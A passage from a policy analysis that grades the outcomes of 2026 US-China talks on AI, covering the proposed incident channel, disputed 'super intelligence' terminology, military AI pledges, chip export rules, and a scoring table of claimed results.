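The September sentences are so similar that officials almost certainly agreed on the wording together, and each side then inserted its own noun. This is enough for level 1. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the September talks as the first.

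The difference between "by" and "in" November has already caused confusion. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, translated the American phrase for its Chinese readers as "before November 2026". On that reading, the deadline passed more than two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting.

The rest of the Chinese list shows how precise these texts can be when officials have settled the details. The trade item includes a reciprocal tariff reduction of $30 billion and an instruction to carry it out. The item on giant pandas gives the number of animals and the zoo that will receive them. The AI item lists no office, official or opening date for the channel.

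The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting have much less in common. Xinhua reported one sentence from Xi on AI, about guarding against safety risks and keeping the technology under human control. Its report has nothing on a military agreement, the dialogue or the channel, but it records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. That plan could include the details missing from the AI channel.

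The claim about military AI comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These promises differ, because a general who approves an air campaign once and then lets software pick every target would keep the last promise but break the first. Until China publishes a version, nobody can tell which of them Xi accepted, if he accepted any.

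### What the term "super intelligence" is worth

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and he wants all American documents to use the new term. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Chinese officials have continued to say "AI". Three days after the summit, Guo spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi also said "AI" in Shenzhen. The agreement on the term stays at level 0 because only one government has confirmed it.

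If China did adopt the term, the two governments would still have to say what it covers. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost everything, while Trump uses it for AI as a whole. A faked video of a Chinese general on an American website could therefore be an "SI incident" in Trump's sense. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, that might not count in the researchers' sense, because the agent could be a brilliant hacker and still poor at many other things. The Chinese text does not define "AI incident" either. Chinese diplomats have long treated harmful content as a security problem, so they might want to count the faked video as an incident even if the Americans did not.

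The presidents could have settled this in November. Trump said they discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The source is weak, but neither government appears to have published a definition.

The word may have some political value, because Trump is less likely to lose interest in a subject he has named. American officials who want time on his calendar for AI safety can use that. Using two nouns also does no harm while officials are only exchanging views, but it becomes a problem when a duty officer has to decide overnight whether an event counts.

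### The incident channel

American descriptions of what would trigger the channel have changed. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan reported. The fact sheet uses the broader term "SI incidents". By November Bessent wanted each government to be able to warn the other quickly if something serious happened with "its models", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

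The words "its models" matter because Chinese companies publish many models that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country use one to attack an American water company, the Chinese government may learn of the attack after the victim does. A channel limited to what a developer's own systems do would exclude such attacks, but one covering every misuse of a downloadable model would require China to report incidents it cannot see.

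There is not enough public information to answer any of the five questions that help to judge a hotline. EconoTimes noted that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. No test or use of the channel has been made public either. The governments may have settled some of this in private, which would be reasonable for phone numbers and staff names. They have less reason to hide which incidents qualify, since companies would need to know that to report them.

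The ministries in charge are an odd choice for talks on AI risk. Bessent and He negotiate tariffs and are busy with a truce that needs renewing. They can get a president's attention quickly, which helps to set up a channel, but an alert about an escaped AI agent should go to people who can trace it and shut it down. Washington can also pass on only what American developers tell it. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it, and a line between two governments would not have shortened the delay.

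The two armed forces are working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which they intend to conclude "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese list. CBS News reported that both governments had confirmed this work. Officials would presumably use the military line for a collision between naval drones and the AI channel for an escaped commercial agent. If a military AI system attacked the wrong network, either could apply, and each office might assume that the other had already called.

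The channel already had a possible use in November. Bessent said on CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks. If American officials had sent Beijing the evidence through the channel before the interview and received an answer, the channel would be at level 3. They may have done so privately, but Reuters did not report Bessent mentioning such an exchange.

### The November exchange and the "minimum guardrails"

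It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, and Yonhap had interpreted the September wording as probably referring to that meeting. Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. If that meeting was the exchange, the governments kept their promise.

The September texts may instead have meant a working session, with specialists who could compare testing methods. Neither government appears to have published a date, a list of participants or an account of one. November is over, so if the texts did mean such a session, it either took place without publicity or did not take place. "Unknown" is the fairest grade. A brief statement from either government would settle the matter, and their silence is a little surprising, since ministries usually announce meetings that went well.

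The "minimum guardrails" are harder to trace. BigGo Finance reported that the presidents had agreed to establish them for managing AI safety, but it listed none. The phrase does not appear in the Chinese readout or in Reuters' report of Bessent's interview. Reuters does describe an agreement on military AI with "human involvement and other safeguards", so the guardrails may be another name for it. The phrase could also be a translator's wording. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so many outlets would have reported a sudden agreement on them. No text or named official supports the phrase, so it is level 0.

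### Conduct beside words

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is still Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said they had ordered few of them. The restrictions broke no promise, because the AI items in the September texts do not mention chips. They do show that the American government sees its technological lead as a way to reduce its risk. Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and in May he said it was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all.

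In Washington, Xi said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Sputnik. From that point of view, the chip rules are part of the problem. China still received Trump three days later and kept AI in its readout, which is mild evidence that Beijing will go on talking while the chip dispute continues. The evidence is only mild because Xi was hosting the APEC summit and would have found it awkward to refuse the visit.

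The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Trump told the APEC meeting that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kratsios had written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that talks with Washington were one path among others. A limited warning system between the two countries is compatible with both positions. A shared standard for testing models would be harder to agree on, because China might want to take it to the UN and the United States might refuse it for that reason.

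Xi gave up nothing by calling for human control, and he had already done so in Washington in September. The call would mean more if a Chinese ministry published an order telling developers which decisions they must leave to people. Neither government seems to have pointed to any rule, test or budget that it adopted because of the talks.

### The scores

The table lists everything that either government, or the press, has presented as a result.

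| Claimed result | Level | Reason | Evidence that would raise or lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva dialogue, May 2024 | 0 | A meeting without an agreed text | Up if records show that a later measure began there |
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | 1 | Nearly identical sentences in both readouts | Up if either state publishes the order that carries it out; down if either disowns it |
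| Promise of government talks, May 2026 | 3, for meeting only | Officials met in New York in September | Down if the talks lapse in 2027 |
| Protocol against non-state actors, May 2026 | 0 | Only the American side announced it | Up if China confirms it or a text appears |
| "Super intelligence" as a shared term | 0 | Only the White House announced it | Up if a Chinese official text uses the term and both sides define it |
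| AI dialogue, September 2026 | 1 | Matching texts, but no named members or agenda | Up if both sides name leaders and set dates for 2027; down if either cancels |
| Exchange due in November 2026 | Unknown | The presidents discussed AI, but there is no public account of a working session | 3 if either side gives a date and participants; 0 if officials say that none took place |
| AI incident channel | 1 | Matching texts, but no office, trigger or opening date | 2 with all of these; 3 after a real alert and a reply; down if either side drops it |
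| Military crisis memorandum | 1 | Both sides say they will conclude it | Up if they sign it and name offices; down if military talks stop again |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | 0 | Only Bessent announced it, in three versions | Up if China publishes the same commitment |
| "Minimum guardrails" | 0 | One outlet's phrase, with no list | Up if an official text sets them out |

The talks have produced nothing above level 1 on the dangers of AI. The only rating of 3 was for officials keeping a promise to meet, and nothing is close to level 4.

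The scale doesn't measure the relationship between the two sides, which is probably the strongest result so far. Bessent has taken part in the discussions since May and speaks for the American side each time, so he and his counterparts have a record of dealing with one another. But they started almost from nothing, because Chhabra and Center worked for the previous administration, and whatever they learned in Geneva about the other side probably left with them.

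### The hopeful reading

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), written before the summit's result was known, asked whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management, and whether later presidential meetings would confirm and extend the progress. They did extend it in September, turning a bare promise to talk into a named dialogue and a channel within about four months. A later Fudan commentary called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising and said the May meeting had helped put the subject in a more pragmatic framework.

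CBS News reported a similar view from analysts, who said the September summit had produced no major breakthroughs but the working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. The channel was also only ten weeks old on 6 December, so a missing procedure is less damning than it would be after a year. The text is vague partly because the subject is new, and the two governments may find it easier to agree on triggers after officials have compared real cases.

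The matching September sentences are the strongest support for the hopeful reading. The two governments committed to the same channel even though they disagreed about the very name of the technology and could easily have issued unrelated statements.

### The sceptical reading

*Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals in Beijing and expected strategic competition to continue unchanged. It described later meetings as a way to manage tensions and test commitments. Stanford University's DigiChina project consulted specialists who were also cautious, and its *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

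The events after September are the sceptics' best evidence. The governments had ten weeks and another presidential meeting in which to name an office, but they announced neither an office nor a date. Bessent returned with a new claim about military AI that China has not confirmed. If this continues, each summit will produce a new announcement while earlier ones are not carried out.

Sceptics can also point to the link with trade. The AI talks began inside the trade consultations, and the same ministers run both. Guo called exchanges on AI "integral" to the wider relationship that the presidents are trying to build. These ties give the AI talks access to top leaders, but a quarrel over tariffs could also end them, as the trade war helped to end the talks behind the 2015 cyber agreement. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new chip curbs, an unfinished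 tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the present calm.

The two readings share most of their facts but differ on whether officials will fill in the details after the summits. On present evidence, the sceptical reading better describes what exists. The hopeful reading is a reasonable forecast, but it should not raise any score yet.

### The no-talks comparison

Without the talks, there would be no AI dialogue and no agreement to open a channel. As far as outsiders can tell, the talks changed nothing else. The Commerce Department would still have restricted chip exports, American companies would still have tested their models, and both militaries would still have kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons. In an AI emergency, the two governments could still have contacted each other through their embassies, though more slowly.

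There is also little sign that the talks delayed or replaced stronger American or Chinese rules. Trump opposed new guardrails for his own reasons.

By a rough calculation with Bayes' rule, the autumn's evidence should change anyone's mind very little. Take the claim that within two years the talks will lead one government to send the other a warning it would otherwise have withheld, and start at a probability of 0.3. Just after the chip curbs, China received Trump and kept AI in its readout. Suppose this had a 0.8 chance if the claim is true and 0.6 even if it is false, since Xi was the host anyway. The probability of the claim rises to about 0.36. Then suppose that ten weeks without a named office had a 0.5 chance if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The probability falls to about 0.26, slightly below where it began. The inputs are guesses, but it would be hard to find plausible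 ones that justify feeling much more confident after Shenzhen than before it.

### Miami and after

The Miami summit is unlikely to produce rules on AI. The United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, as Stan reported. The summit could easily produce details about the channel, however, because both presidents will be there and need only publish the names of two offices, a list of triggers and an opening date. Matching readouts with all of these would bring the channel to level 2. A readout that only "welcomes" the dialogue should leave every score unchanged.

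If no such details come out of Miami, the end of March 2027, six months after the agreement, is a fair deadline. By the end of September 2027, the channel should have carried at least one real alert and one reply. Anyone judging the talks can prepare to check this by starting a dated list of AI incidents that affect both countries. Officials may keep some uses secret, but over a year a working channel would probably leave traces, such as a company receiving a warning that could only have come from the other country.

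The trade truce may put the AI talks to a harder test sooner. If the tariff talks break down this winter but the AI officials still meet on schedule, that would be better evidence than anything the presidents said in Shenzhen.
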